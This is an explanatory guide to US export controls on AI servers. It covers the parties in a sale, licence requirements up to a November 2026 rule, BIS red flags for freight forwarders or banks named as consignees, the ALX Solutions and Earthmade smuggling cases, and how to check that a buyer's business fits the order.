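# Freight Forwarders and Logistics Firms as Consignees for AI Servers: Red Flags and Due Diligence

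## The goods, the parties to a sale and the US controls

A freight forwarder arranges the transport of other people's goods. It books space on an aircraft or ship, prepares the papers and sees the cargo through customs, but it normally neither buys nor uses the goods. The consignee is the party named on a shipping document to receive the delivery. The consignee's identity matters much more for AI servers than for most cargo, because US law allows some recipients to have the servers without a licence but sets a presumption against sales to others, and a seller often knows the recipient only as a name on an order.

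The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In May 2025 BIS warned exporters about schemes to divert AI chips by sending them to a user or destination other than the one authorised or declared. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists red flags, which are facts about a transaction that suggest an improper use, user or destination and that a seller must resolve before shipping. One red flag is a freight forwarder, logistics company, mail centre or financial institution named as the recipient of a large quantity of AI servers, because such a business has no evident use for them. To apply that warning, a seller has to know what the machines are, who takes part in selling them, and when the sale needs a licence.

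### An eight-chip server and its classification

The usual unit of trade is a server with eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. NVIDIA, the largest maker of these chips, also sells a complete server of this type, the DGX B300. It is 44 centimetres high and 90 deep, and fills ten units of a standard equipment rack. The version with its own power supplies weighs 168 kilograms, or 208 in its packaging. It draws 14.5 kilowatts through twelve power inlets and needs incoming air no warmer than 30°C. Eight network ports, each running at 800 gigabits per second, connect it to other servers in a cluster. Forty of these servers weigh more than eight tonnes in their packaging and draw 580 kilowatts before any power for cooling, so nobody runs that many in an ordinary office or parcel depot.

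The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted such machines in October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS justified the restrictions on the grounds that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and to monitor its own citizens. The chips also have many harmless uses, but the licence requirement depends on the hardware's performance and destination, regardless of how a particular buyer intends to use it.

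The measure of performance is "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main threshold for data-centre chips at 4,800. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under the strictest control if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon, reaches 5.92. Without that provision, a maker could sell several small chips in place of one large one. Current AI chips are far above the main threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 or H200 chips add up to 12 million TPP, or about 16,000 each, and the H100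 is several years old.

Every item on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number. Controlled AI chips come under 3A090, and computers and assemblies containing them come under 4A090, but many complete servers are classified under 5A992.z. Entry 5A992 is in the encryption part of the list, and servers ordinarily include encryption. The "z" marks a product that also reaches the performance of a controlled AI chip. BIS added "z" paragraphs to nine entries in 2023, after exporters complained that the catch-all wording from 2022 left them unable to classify their goods.

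Since November 2023, exporters have had to print these numbers on the commercial invoice and put the "z" classification at the start of the goods description in the export filing. A forwarder or reseller can therefore tell from the invoice that the crates hold controlled AI servers. A missing or different number is a reason to ask questions.

### One ordinary sale

Suppose a cloud-computing company in Malaysia wants forty servers for its data centre. NVIDIA makes the chips and sells them on boards of eight to a server maker. Supermicro, a US server maker, builds these boards into its own air-cooled server, adding the chassis, networking and power (Supermicro, 2026). It might sell to the cloud company directly, but often the sale goes through a reseller. In this example, the reseller is a Singapore firm that has the customer relationship, places the order and pays.

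The reseller or the server maker appoints a freight forwarder. The forwarder collects the crates, books an airline and, if authorised, files the export data with the US government. In Malaysia, the forwarder's local office or a partner firm takes possession, clears customs and sends the crates by lorry to the data centre, where engineers install the servers. The aircraft may stop in a third country on the way, which is called transshipment and is lawful in itself.

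By the time the servers are running, half a dozen businesses have handled either the goods or the money, and the server maker may have dealt with only one of them. It can know even less in a routed export, where the US seller hands the goods to a forwarder that the foreign buyer has appointed as its agent, and the buyer controls the shipment.

### The parties as the regulations define them

Section 748.5 of the EAR defines the roles of these businesses. It describes the parties that an exporter enters on a licence application, but the same definitions appear in the EAR's general glossary. The table applies them to the sale just described. A "principal party in interest" is, broadly, a party with its own stake in the deal rather than an agent working for a fee.

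| Party | Role under § 748.5 | Can it be a forwarding agent? | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchaser | The person abroad who contracts to buy the goods for delivery to the ultimate consignee | "In most cases" no | The Singapore reseller |
| Intermediate consignee | An agent for a principal party in interest who takes possession in order to deliver the goods to the ultimate consignee | Yes, and so can a bank | The forwarder's Malaysian office |
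| Ultimate consignee | The principal party in interest abroad who receives the goods | No | The cloud company |
| End user | The person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods | No | The cloud company |

Under the US rules, the ultimate consignee "is not a forwarding agent or other intermediary". The rules allow exceptions for the purchaser but none for the ultimate consignee or the end user, although one company may be both ultimate consignee and end user. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 748* reproduces the instructions for a signed statement that some licence applicants must collect from their buyers. Under those instructions, a bank or freight forwarder "is not acceptable as the Ultimate Consignee".

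A forwarder can properly appear in the export documents as an intermediate consignee, which makes it a party to the transaction, with legal consequences. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters that they need a licence if the forwarder is on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties to which exports require special permission, even if the buyer and the user are not. The EAR do not allow a forwarder to be the final recipient. If the documents name one as the final recipient, either somebody has filled in the form wrongly or the documents omit the real recipient.

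Exporters also report shipments electronically under the Foreign Trade Regulations, which the Census Bureau administers and which have their own definition of the ultimate consignee. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023) gives it as the "person, party, or designee" abroad that actually receives the shipment. This wording does not exclude forwarders, so on its own it might seem to cover a warehouse that signs for the crates. The two definitions lead to the same name for licensed goods, because the name in the filing must match the name on the licence. For goods that need no licence, the exporter reports the ultimate consignee "as known at the time of export".

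Even a truthful export filing can omit the user of the goods. The Census Bureau advises that asking a foreign reseller to name its customers shows diligence, but the reseller may refuse for competitive reasons. The exporter may then report the reseller as the ultimate consignee, with a code showing that it resells. A filing can also omit the buyer. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Part II* (2023), if a foreign buyer pays for goods and has them delivered directly to another party, the filing names the recipient rather than the buyer. In the example, an official who had only the export filing would see forty servers going to a Malaysian company, but not that the Singapore reseller had bought them.

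### When a sale needs a licence

The controls still apply to the goods after they leave the United States. An export is the first shipment abroad. A reexport is a later shipment from one foreign country to another, and a "transfer (in-country)" is a change of user or use within the same country. Each can need a licence. Servers exported lawfully to Malaysia still need a licence before anyone reexports them to China.

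In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to send controlled AI chips, and computers containing them, to China, the only destination the requirement then covered. BIS announced that it would review most applications under a presumption of denial. For US export purposes, China includes Hong Kong.

A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to more countries. Under a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence for every destination in the EAR's Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also on either of two lists of more trusted countries. D:5 lists arms-embargoed destinations, including China. BIS justified the change by the risk that chips might be diverted to China through a neighbouring or friendly country. It did not intend to stop trade with the added countries, and it would generally presume approval for destinations outside D:5 and Macau. The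 rule also required a licence for shipments to companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau, wherever in the world they take delivery.

Singapore and Malaysia were outside the list of destinations that needed a licence, and so were Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

That nearly changed in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences worldwide, with exceptions for favoured countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters had to work out which of the older requirements still applied. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026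 that the 2023 headquarters requirement remained in force. Law firms still describe the controls in this period differently. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) summarises them as covering China, Macau and companies headquartered there, whereas Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats the wider D:1 and D:4 requirement as only now restored by BIS. On either account, a sale to a genuine Malaysian or Singaporean user could go ahead without a licence.

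BIS also eased its licensing policy for some chips bound for China itself. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, exporters still have to apply for a license, but BIS reviews applications case by case for certain chips below 21,000 TPP going to China or Macau.

The current position dates from 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It is an interim final rule, so it is binding while BIS collects comments. It uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules have "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and puts duties on sales to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand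 and Brazil to the countries for which a licence is required, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can designate further countries.

Under one large exception, exporters need no licence to send servers to the five countries if the recipient is a company that is headquartered in the United States or has its ultimate parent there, provided they report the sales. According to the National Law Review (2026), this test applies to the ultimate consignee or the end user, and the reports are due on the first business day of the following month. The reports must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Goods already in transit on the day of publication may be delivered under the old terms if they arrive within 30 days.

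| Where the servers are going | Licence needed since 19 November 2026? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau or another D:5 destination, or a company headquartered in one, anywhere | Yes | Presumption of denial; case by case for some lower-performance chips to China and Macau |
| D:1 and D:4 destinations (apart from the more trusted countries) | Yes | Presumption of approval |
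| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for sales involving only certain pre-approved parties | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient is US-headquartered and the exporter files reports | Case by case |
| Other countries | Generally no | None, unless the headquarters or data-centre controls apply |

### What the recipient's name decides

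Before 19 November, an order for forty servers addressed to a company in Shenzhen needed a licence that BIS would very likely refuse. The same order addressed to an independent company in Malaysia needed only the ordinary export filing, and no licensing officer examined the buyer before the servers shipped. Whether the seller had to apply for a licence depended on who would really receive the servers and where that company had its headquarters, which the buyer knew but the seller could judge only from the documents.

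So the obvious course for a Chinese buyer who could not get a licence was to find a company in Singapore or Malaysia willing to lend its name. The sale still needed a licence if the goods were really for China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as insisting that the headquarters requirement has always covered a company that buys through others, as well as the named consignee and end user. But the false name hid the facts that made a licence necessary, so a seller who took it at face value had no reason to apply for one, and BIS had no application to refuse. The EAR limits how far a seller can use such papers as a defence, because its definition of knowledge includes deliberate avoidance of the facts.

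Under the November rule, an official reviews a licence application before the seller can ship to the five countries. The application has to name the parties and, under the application rules in force in August 2026, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, include a purchase order and the total TPP of the goods. BIS generally caps the licensed quantity at the figure on that order. It may reject a hastily invented recipient but approve one with a registered office, a plausible website and a real lease, because it reviews what the applicant submits, and much of that comes from the buyer. The servers would then ship under a valid-looking licence for a customer who will never use them.

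A buyer can also still avoid a licence application by naming a false recipient, for example by misusing the exception for American companies. If the papers for a sale to Malaysia falsely show that a US parent controls the consignee, the seller ships without a licence, and BIS may not receive the report until some weeks after the goods have left. The reports do not delay shipments, but they do create a record of names that investigators can compare from month to month, which the old licence-free sales did not.

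The controls also leave a geographic gap. Japan and Germany, for example, are not on any of the lists in the table, so a genuine local buyer there generally needs no licence, and people who used a Malaysian front company in 2025 can register their next one elsewhere. BIS can add countries as the trade moves, but only after it notices the change. In the D:1 and D:4 countries, where a licence is required, naming a false local user still changes BIS's presumption from denial to approval.

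The false recipient may even be American. A delivery from a server maker in California to a warehouse in Texas is not an export, and the country lists do not apply until somebody sends the servers abroad. BIS's May 2025 guidance therefore applies several of its red flags to both domestic and foreign customers.

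## When a forwarder, bank or mail centre named as consignee is a red flag

The May 2025 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) contains eleven red flags, and numbers 6 and 8 apply most directly to forwarders and similar businesses named as recipients. Red flag 6 covers parties "listed as ultimate consignees or listed in the 'consign to' field" that "do not typically engage in business consistent with requiring a large quantity" of advanced computing chips, or of servers containing them. BIS's examples are financial institutions, mail centres, freight forwarders, logistics companies, and retailers that do not deal in electronics. Red flag 8 applies when the "reported end user, wherever located, is not a unique storefront for that organization". BIS's examples are a legal office, a virtual office, and a shipping and receiving company.

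A sale can raise one of these flags without the other. An order consigned to a forwarder's warehouse raises flag 6 even if nobody has named an end user. If the papers name a cloud company as both consignee and end user, flag 6 does not apply, but flag 8 does if the company's only address is the forwarder's warehouse. Flag 8 will also apply to some honest firms, since small companies often register at the office of a lawyer or company secretary. Such a firm should easily be able to give a second address where the servers will run.

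### An old warning with a new list of names

BIS's red flag about freight forwarders long predates the smuggling of AI servers. BIS's general guidance to exporters, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, as amended through May 1997, lists twelve red flags for goods of every kind. The ninth reads: "A freight forwarding firm is listed as the product's final destination." By January 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* listed twenty-nine red flags, and the wording of the ninth was unchanged.

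The 2025 flag (flag 6) is broader in most respects than the old one (flag 9 of the general list). It adds banks, mail centres and some retailers, and it covers whoever is in the "consign to" field as well as the declared ultimate consignee. But it applies only to large quantities, whereas the old flag has no minimum, so a single server with a forwarder as its final destination raises flag 9. BIS issued the 2025 flags in addition to the general list, so a seller cannot dismiss a small order because flag 6 covers only large ones.

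The examples in flag 6 begin with "other financial institutions", which is an odd phrase in advice to companies that sell chips. BIS probably adapted it from an earlier warning to banks.

BIS does not appear to have amended flag 6 or flag 8 since May 2025. Its later publications on these chips deal with related problems. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) concerns companies headquartered in China and other restricted destinations. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule of November 2026 did add a red flag for cases where a data centre cannot or will not give the exporter enough information about its own customers.

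Under BIS's general guidance, an exporter that sees no red flags can rely on what the customer says and has no duty to "go behind" it. Once the exporter learns of a red flag, it has to ask about the end use, the end user and the ultimate country of destination. The sale can proceed if the answers explain the flag. An exporter that ships without an explanation risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation, a term the regulations define broadly. BIS also states that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR", so naming a forwarder on an order is not in itself an offence.

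An exporter cannot protect itself by avoiding information about the consignee. BIS warns firms against cutting off information that would reach them in the normal course of business, and a firm can be liable for what one of its employees knew. If a shipping clerk sees that the consignee of forty servers is a parcel depot, the company may be held responsible for that knowledge even if the clerk told nobody.

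### What the name leaves out

Forwarders, mail centres and banks usually handle goods for someone else. A mail centre accepts parcels for people who rent boxes from it, and a bank lends money against goods or pays for them on a customer's behalf. These businesses do not normally run large AI models for themselves, so if one of them is the last party listed on the papers for forty servers, the servers are most likely for someone who is not listed.

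BIS explains this reasoning in another flag on the general list, number 21, which concerns distributors. Its main example is a request to ship chip-making equipment to a distributor that has no factory. Because the distributor "would never be the end user of such equipment", BIS treats the ultimate owner or beneficiary as unknown, and the exporter has to resolve the uncertainty before going ahead. BIS applies this particularly to goods whose users a supplier would typically know, including advanced computing items. That is reasonable for AI servers, because a customer spending millions of dollars on them usually wants to discuss power, cooling, networking and support before they arrive, and it is hard to do that without revealing who will operate them and where.

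Flag 21 also matters for ordinary resellers. If a reseller will not name its customers, an exporter can file correctly by reporting the reseller and still have an unresolved red flag, because the filing rules and the BIS guidance serve different purposes.

A forwarder named as consignee shows that information about the end user is missing. It does not show that the servers are going to China, or even that anyone is lying. This flag is easier to act on than a vague suspicion about a customer, because the seller knows to ask which company will run the machines and at what address. Verifying the answer is a separate and usually harder problem.

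### How quantity changes the strength of the flag

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives no figure for a "large quantity". Its related flag on customers with residential addresses applies only if the number of chips is inconsistent with the customer's individual or personal use. The same approach works for companies, by comparing the size of the order with what the company itself needs.

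A logistics group might buy one eight-chip server to plan routes or analyse images from its warehouse cameras. That would be a little unusual, but its technical staff could explain it in a short call. An order for forty servers would be much harder to explain, and a mail centre has no obvious use for even one. As the order grows, fewer firms of this kind could have an honest use for it, and a diverter stands to gain more.

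Banks need more careful checking because a large bank may run its own data centres and buy dozens of servers to detect fraud or price securities. The word "typically" in flag 6 allows for this. In such a sale, the order should come from the bank's technology department, the delivery address should be a data centre, and the bank should sign the end-user statement itself. If forty servers are consigned to a bank's trade-finance office, they almost certainly belong to one of the bank's customers.

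Sellers should also track the total that each buyer has sent to each consignee or address, including any orders they know the buyer placed under other company names. A buyer who expects an order for forty servers to attract attention can instead order four a month through the same forwarder for ten months. None of those orders looks large, so a clerk who checks each one separately will approve them all.

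### Ordinary reasons for an intermediary's name

A forwarder, bank or warehouse may be named as consignee for several legitimate reasons. In each case, another document should name the real recipient, and the seller can ask to see it.

The most common legitimate reason for naming a forwarder as consignee is consolidation. Airlines charge less per kilogram for larger loads, so a forwarder often combines several customers' goods into one booking. The whole load travels under a master air waybill, which is the carrier's receipt for the cargo and evidence of the contract to carry it. The master air waybill names the forwarder as shipper and its own office or agent at the destination as consignee. The airline does not deal with the individual customers, so the forwarder issues a separate house air waybill for each of them, which should name the actual recipient. If the house air waybill also names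 the forwarder as consignee, consolidation does not explain why.

When a shipment travels alone, under a master waybill with no house waybill, the master should name the real recipient. BIS does not tie the "consign to" field in flag 6 to any particular document, but applying the flag to master waybills for consolidated loads would make little sense, because every consolidated air shipment would raise it.

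Under a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay the seller once the seller presents documents proving shipment. The bank may then have paid for servers before its own customer has paid the bank, and it may want control over them in the meantime. It therefore asks to be named as consignee, so that the carrier hands over the crates only when the bank agrees. Holding the air waybill would not give the bank that control because an air waybill, unlike some bills of lading for sea freight, carries no title to the goods.

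The letter of credit should name the buyer as the applicant, the seller should invoice that buyer, and the waybill should list the buyer as the party to notify when the goods arrive. The bank can be an intermediate consignee in the US export filing. If the applicant is a reseller, the banking papers can all be in order without naming the company that will use the servers, so the seller has to get that name from the end-user statement. A bank that has no financing agreement with anyone in the sale has no reason to be on the waybill.

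Warehouses and rack integrators are harder to judge. A customer may have servers sent to a warehouse because its data centre isn't ready, or to an integrator because it wants them delivered in finished racks. An integrator mounts the servers in cabinets, adds switches, power and cabling, tests everything together and sends the racks on. Its engineers and large electricity supply make it look like a more plausible destination for AI servers than a parcel depot, but the servers still belong to someone else. The integrator's work order should name its customer, and the purchase order should give both a delivery address and an installation address. The Bureau of Industry and Security recommends that sellers collect both addresses, and it treats not knowing either one as a red flag by itself.

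If the integrator is in Singapore and the data centre is in Malaysia, the seller should report Malaysia as the country of ultimate destination. It should also ask when the racks will leave Singapore and who will carry them. A stop of several weeks gives a dishonest customer time to prepare a second set of papers, while the set the seller has on file still looks fine.

### Billed in Singapore, delivered elsewhere

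A buyer may also have its billing office in one country and its servers in another. Multinational companies often buy through a regional office, and resellers often sell across borders. Singapore is the best-known example. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a compilation of press reports from November 2026, gives Singapore's share of NVIDIA's worldwide revenue as 22 per cent, with only 1 per cent of the chips used there, according to 2025 statistics. If both figures are shares of NVIDIA's worldwide sales, well over nine-tenths of what the company bills in Singapore is used elsewhere. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country.

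In a sale like this, the invoice should show the Singapore company's address as the buyer's and the foreign site's address as the place of delivery. The house waybill and the US export filing should name the company that receives the servers and the country where they are delivered. The end-user statement should give the same site. Singapore should appear only as the buyer's place of business, unless the goods stop there on the way.

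A difference between the billing and delivery countries is weak evidence of diversion because most sales through Singapore have one, whether honest or dishonest. A seller that treated it as decisive would have to stop nearly all of those sales. A forwarder named as the ultimate consignee is much stronger evidence, because correctly completed papers should never show that.

Still, a sale through several countries can make the final destination very hard to establish afterwards. In March 2025 Singapore was investigating a suspected fraud involving servers that had gone on to Malaysia. According to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025), the minister K. Shanmugam said the authorities did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination, and Singapore had asked both Malaysia and the United States for information. A seller in California that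 waits until after delivery to ask is unlikely to learn more than the government of the country where the sale took place, which has police powers and can get the companies' banks to cooperate.

The November 2026 rule has slowed these sales. *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, a December 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, describes shipments stalling while suppliers and buyers work out which documents they need. Singapore resellers must now obtain a US licence before selling the servers on, even to a customer in Singapore, and buyers must disclose what happens to the goods downstream, which is information the piece says they may not easily have. A reseller's delay in naming its customer is therefore slightly less suspicious, but the seller still needs the name.

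### Comparing the papers

People prepare these documents at different times and for different purposes, so they need not all name the same party. The table shows which party each document should identify in an ordinary sale, and where an intermediary can properly appear.

| Document | Who prepares it | Party it should identify | Proper place for a forwarder, bank or warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer | The buyer, and the company and site that will receive the servers | As a delivery stop, if the order also gives the installation site |
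| Commercial invoice | Seller | The buyer under "sold to"; the ultimate consignee under "ship to" | As a delivery stop, with the ultimate consignee also named |
| Master air waybill | Airline, or forwarder on its behalf | For a combined load, the forwarder's office or agent; for a direct shipment, the real recipient | Consignee of a combined load |
| House air waybill | Forwarder | The ultimate consignee | A bank under a letter of credit, with the buyer as the party to notify; a staging warehouse, if the other papers name the recipient |
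| US export filing | Exporter, or a forwarder it has authorised | The ultimate consignee and the country of ultimate destination | Intermediate consignee |
| End-user statement | End user | The end user and the installation address | In its own role only, never as end user of goods it merely handles |

The seller will not always have the full set of documents. Often only the forwarder and the airline hold the master waybill, and in a routed export, where the foreign buyer appoints the forwarder, the seller may have to ask for the filing data. The seller should have the purchase order, the invoice and the end-user statement before anything ships, and can compare those three first, then give the forwarder the correct recipient for the house waybill.

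In the earlier example, a cloud company in Malaysia buys forty servers through a Singapore reseller, here for a data centre in Johor. The reseller's purchase order gives its Singapore office as the billing address and the data centre as the delivery and installation address. The server maker's invoice lists the reseller as buyer and the cloud company as recipient, and it carries the classification 5A992.z. The master air waybill names the forwarder's Kuala Lumpur office as consignee because the crates are travelling with other customers' cargo. The house waybill names the cloud company in Johor. The export filing lists the cloud company as ultimate consignee, the Kuala Lumpur office as intermediate consignee, and Malaysia as the destination. A manager at the cloud company has signed the end-user statement, which covers forty servers and gives the same Johor address. If the sale took place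 after 19 November 2026, the licence also names the cloud company.

The documents in this set name three businesses in two countries, and one lists a forwarder as the consignee. None of this is a problem, because each business has the same role throughout, the quantity never changes, and every document that should give a final address gives the same one.

Now suppose the same reseller sends a purchase order with a different delivery address, a unit in a cargo complex near Kuala Lumpur airport. The invoice shows the same address, and the house waybill names the forwarder that rents the unit. The party to notify is an employee of the reseller. The draft export filing lists the forwarder as ultimate consignee. The end-user statement, signed by the reseller rather than the user, names a cloud company that nobody at the server maker has dealt with, gives the cargo unit as its address, and leaves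 the installation site "to be confirmed".

This sale raises flags 6 and 8. A careless employee could have made any one of these entries, but together they leave the seller with no address where anyone could run forty servers and no statement from the company that supposedly wants them. Whatever the explanation, the export filing is wrong, because under the EAR a forwarding agent cannot be the ultimate consignee.

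The reseller may have a good explanation. Perhaps the forwarder is storing the crates until a new hall opens in Johor, and an inexperienced clerk put the storage address on every form. The reseller could then produce the storage contract, the name of the data centre and a statement signed by its operator, and the server maker could check them before anybody corrected the forms. If the reseller simply sends back the same forms with a new company name in place of the forwarder's, the red flag disappears but the server maker has learned almost nothing about where the servers will go. The speed of the correction is also a reason for doubt.

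A consistent set of papers has the same weakness. It shows that the people who prepared the documents agreed on a story, or that one person prepared all of them. A competent smuggler will, where possible, name a shell company as the end user instead of a forwarder, so flag 6 mostly catches people who are careless or don't expect anyone to check. The flag can also fail when different businesses see different papers, as allegedly happened in the ALX case.

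### ALX Solutions

In August 2025 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who are accused of using ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, California, to export AI chips to China without licences between October 2022 and July 2025. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* puts the value of the exports at tens of millions of dollars. The charge, under the Export Control Reform Act, carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

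The founders set up ALX Solutions shortly after the United States began requiring licences for these chips, according to the complaint. BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*, which draws on the court papers, reports that the company had three known employees. Geng handled the finances and Yang was the secretary; the papers do not name the chief executive. The company did not appear to have a website, though a cloud-computing business called ALX-Cloud described itself online as a subsidiary.

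Investigators compared export records, business records and company websites, and concluded that a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones had gone to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. These companies had no evident use for the goods. The Justice Department describes both countries as common transshipment points for concealing illegal shipments to China.

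According to prosecutors, ALX received no money from the companies to which it was supposedly exporting the chips. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid for them instead, in numerous payments that included $1 million from a company in China in January 2024. ALX could not lawfully send the chips to either place without a licence. A forwarder that had really bought the chips would have paid for them itself, and if it was only carrying them for a customer in Singapore or Malaysia, that customer would normally have paid.

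US customs officers checked the December 2024 shipment. It contained NVIDIA H100 chips and GeForce RTX 4090 graphics processors, and prosecutors say ALX had falsely labelled it. A search of ALX's office the following summer turned up the defendants' phones. According to the Justice Department, these held messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law.

ALX gave its supplier a different destination for the goods. Devdiscourse's *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips*, a republished news-agency story, reports that ALX bought more than 200 H100 chips from Supermicro between August 2023 and July 2024 and declared that the customers were in Singapore and Japan. A 2023 invoice for more than $28.4 million covered an order for a company in Singapore. According to court papers seen by the BBC, a US export control officer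 there could not verify that the goods had arrived and found that the company did not exist at the address given.

So Supermicro may never have seen the forwarders' names. It was selling to a company in California, and when ALX told it about the destination, ALX gave the name of a customer, which is what a seller should ask for. The consignee red flag was in the export records, where ALX was the exporter and, according to prosecutors, did not want to resolve it. A rule about the consignee's line of business could have helped the forwarders and carriers that handled the shipments, or officials looking through the records. To discover the problem from its own papers, Supermicro would have had to check whether the Singapore customer existed.

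Supermicro's side of the sale had other warning signs, such as a new company with very few staff placing very large orders. BIS did not issue its specific flags for AI chips until May 2025, after these sales, but its general list already included a customer with little or no business background. Supermicro told the BBC it was "firmly committed to compliance" with US export rules and would not comment on a continuing case. An NVIDIA spokesperson said even relatively small exporters and shipments undergo thorough review. If the allegations are true, at least 20 shipments got through that review before the one in December 2024.

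A later California case shows why a seller should not rely on the payment pattern in ALX. At the end of September 2026, prosecutors filed an indictment accusing Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that Lui allegedly gave manufacturers false documents naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight forwarders ship the servers on from there. One purchase order was for 27 H100 servers, at about $7.6 million. The packing list listed Kuala Lumpur, but according to the indictment, an associate of Lui's emailed a Malaysian official soon afterwards to say that all 27 had gone to China.

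Here, though, the money came from the declared region. Prosecutors say that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipment companies based in Malaysia. A seller checking only for payments from China or Hong Kong would have seen nothing wrong. But a shipment company moves goods for other people, so when it spends this much on servers, as when it is named as their consignee, the seller has reason to ask whose servers they are and whose money is paying for them. Lui is charged with conspiracy, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

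The ALX case has probably progressed since the first hearing in August 2025, when a judge ordered Geng's release on a $250,000 bond and set a detention hearing for Yang. Neither entered a plea. *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles federal court on 16 January 2026 to conspiring to unlawfully export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" to China. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a California court sentenced a Chinese national on 12 June to one year and one day in prison for the same kind of conspiracy. The federal prosecutors' office that had charged Geng and Yang announced the sentence. The nationality, place and value all match the ALX complaint, but they fit both defendants equally well. The link to ALX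 is unconfirmed, so the accusations against Geng and Yang remain allegations.

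## Testing whether the buyer's business fits the order

In its May 2025 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells sellers of AI servers to evaluate "whether the customer's line of business is consistent with the ordered items". The advice is for new customers, especially those outside Country Group A:1, which excludes Singapore and Malaysia. BIS's general list of red flags has long included goods that do not fit the buyer's line of business, such as several sophisticated lasers ordered by a small bakery. A seller can recognise a parcel depot on an order form without research, but most buyers take more work to check, because names like ALX Solutions and Earthmade Computer sound suitable for a company that buys servers.

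BIS does not explain how to carry out this evaluation or how poor the fit has to be before a seller should worry. In practice, the seller has to compare the order with what the company has done before, what it can afford, and what it can physically run.

BIS suggests starting by having the customer write down its line of business, website, contact details and role in the sale, and whether it will use the goods, hold them in stock, resell them, rent out computing power or do something else with them. What the customer must then prove depends on that answer. A company that will use 64 servers itself must show that it has somewhere to run them, and a reseller must show that it has a customer for them. The seller should get the answer in writing before explaining its concerns, because a dishonest buyer who knows which answer will end the questions will give that one.

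### What a company register can prove

The next step is to buy the company's official record from the government register, because a copy supplied by the buyer may be out of date or altered. The record costs very little. The three registers that come up most often in these sales hold different information.

| | Singapore | Malaysia | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority | Companies Commission of Malaysia | Companies Registry |
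| Stated business | A main and a secondary activity, each with a standard industry code | Nature of business, with standard industry codes | A short description on the separate business registration certificate |
| Share capital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts of a small private company | Often absent, because many solvent ones are exempt from filing | Often absent, because many may file a certificate instead | Absent, because private companies do not file accounts publicly |
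| Nearest thing to a "business licence" | No general licence; some trades need their own | Local council's licence for the business premises | Business registration certificate from the tax department |

A sale to a Hong Kong buyer needs a licence whatever the company does. The Hong Kong register is still useful when a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia names a Hong Kong company as its affiliate or relies on that company's track record.

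A company chooses its own activity code and can change it later with a simple filing, so a data-hosting code is little evidence that an order for 64 AI servers fits the buyer's business. A freight-forwarding code still counts against the order. The date the company adopted the code can be more useful than the code itself. If an older extract, perhaps from a credit-reference agency, shows that the company was registered as a furniture business until two months before the order, the seller should ask why the code changed.

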